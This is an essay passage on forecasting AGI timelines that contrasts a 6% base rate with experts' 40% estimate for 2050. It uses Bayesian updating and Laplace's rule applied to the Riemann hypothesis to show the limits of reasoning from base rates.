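He meant these figures as a starting point, to be adjusted for what people know about actual AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts in effect gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2050. Moving from 6% to 40% requires evidence that is about ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2050 as if it doesn't. Someone who finds METR's results at Anthropic and the mathematics of 2026 that persuasive can reasonably accept the 40%, while someone who thinks steady progress on tests would look much the same either way should stay nearer 6%.

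The Riemann hypothesis shows the risk of relying too much on the starting point. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used it as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict, and suggested that its age was a hint that a proof was probably not close. At the start of 2026, after 166 years without a proof, Laplace's rule gave a 1 in 168 chance of one that year. One surprise doesn't refute a method that allows for surprises, but those odds were based on a long period in which only people did mathematics, and that was no longer true.
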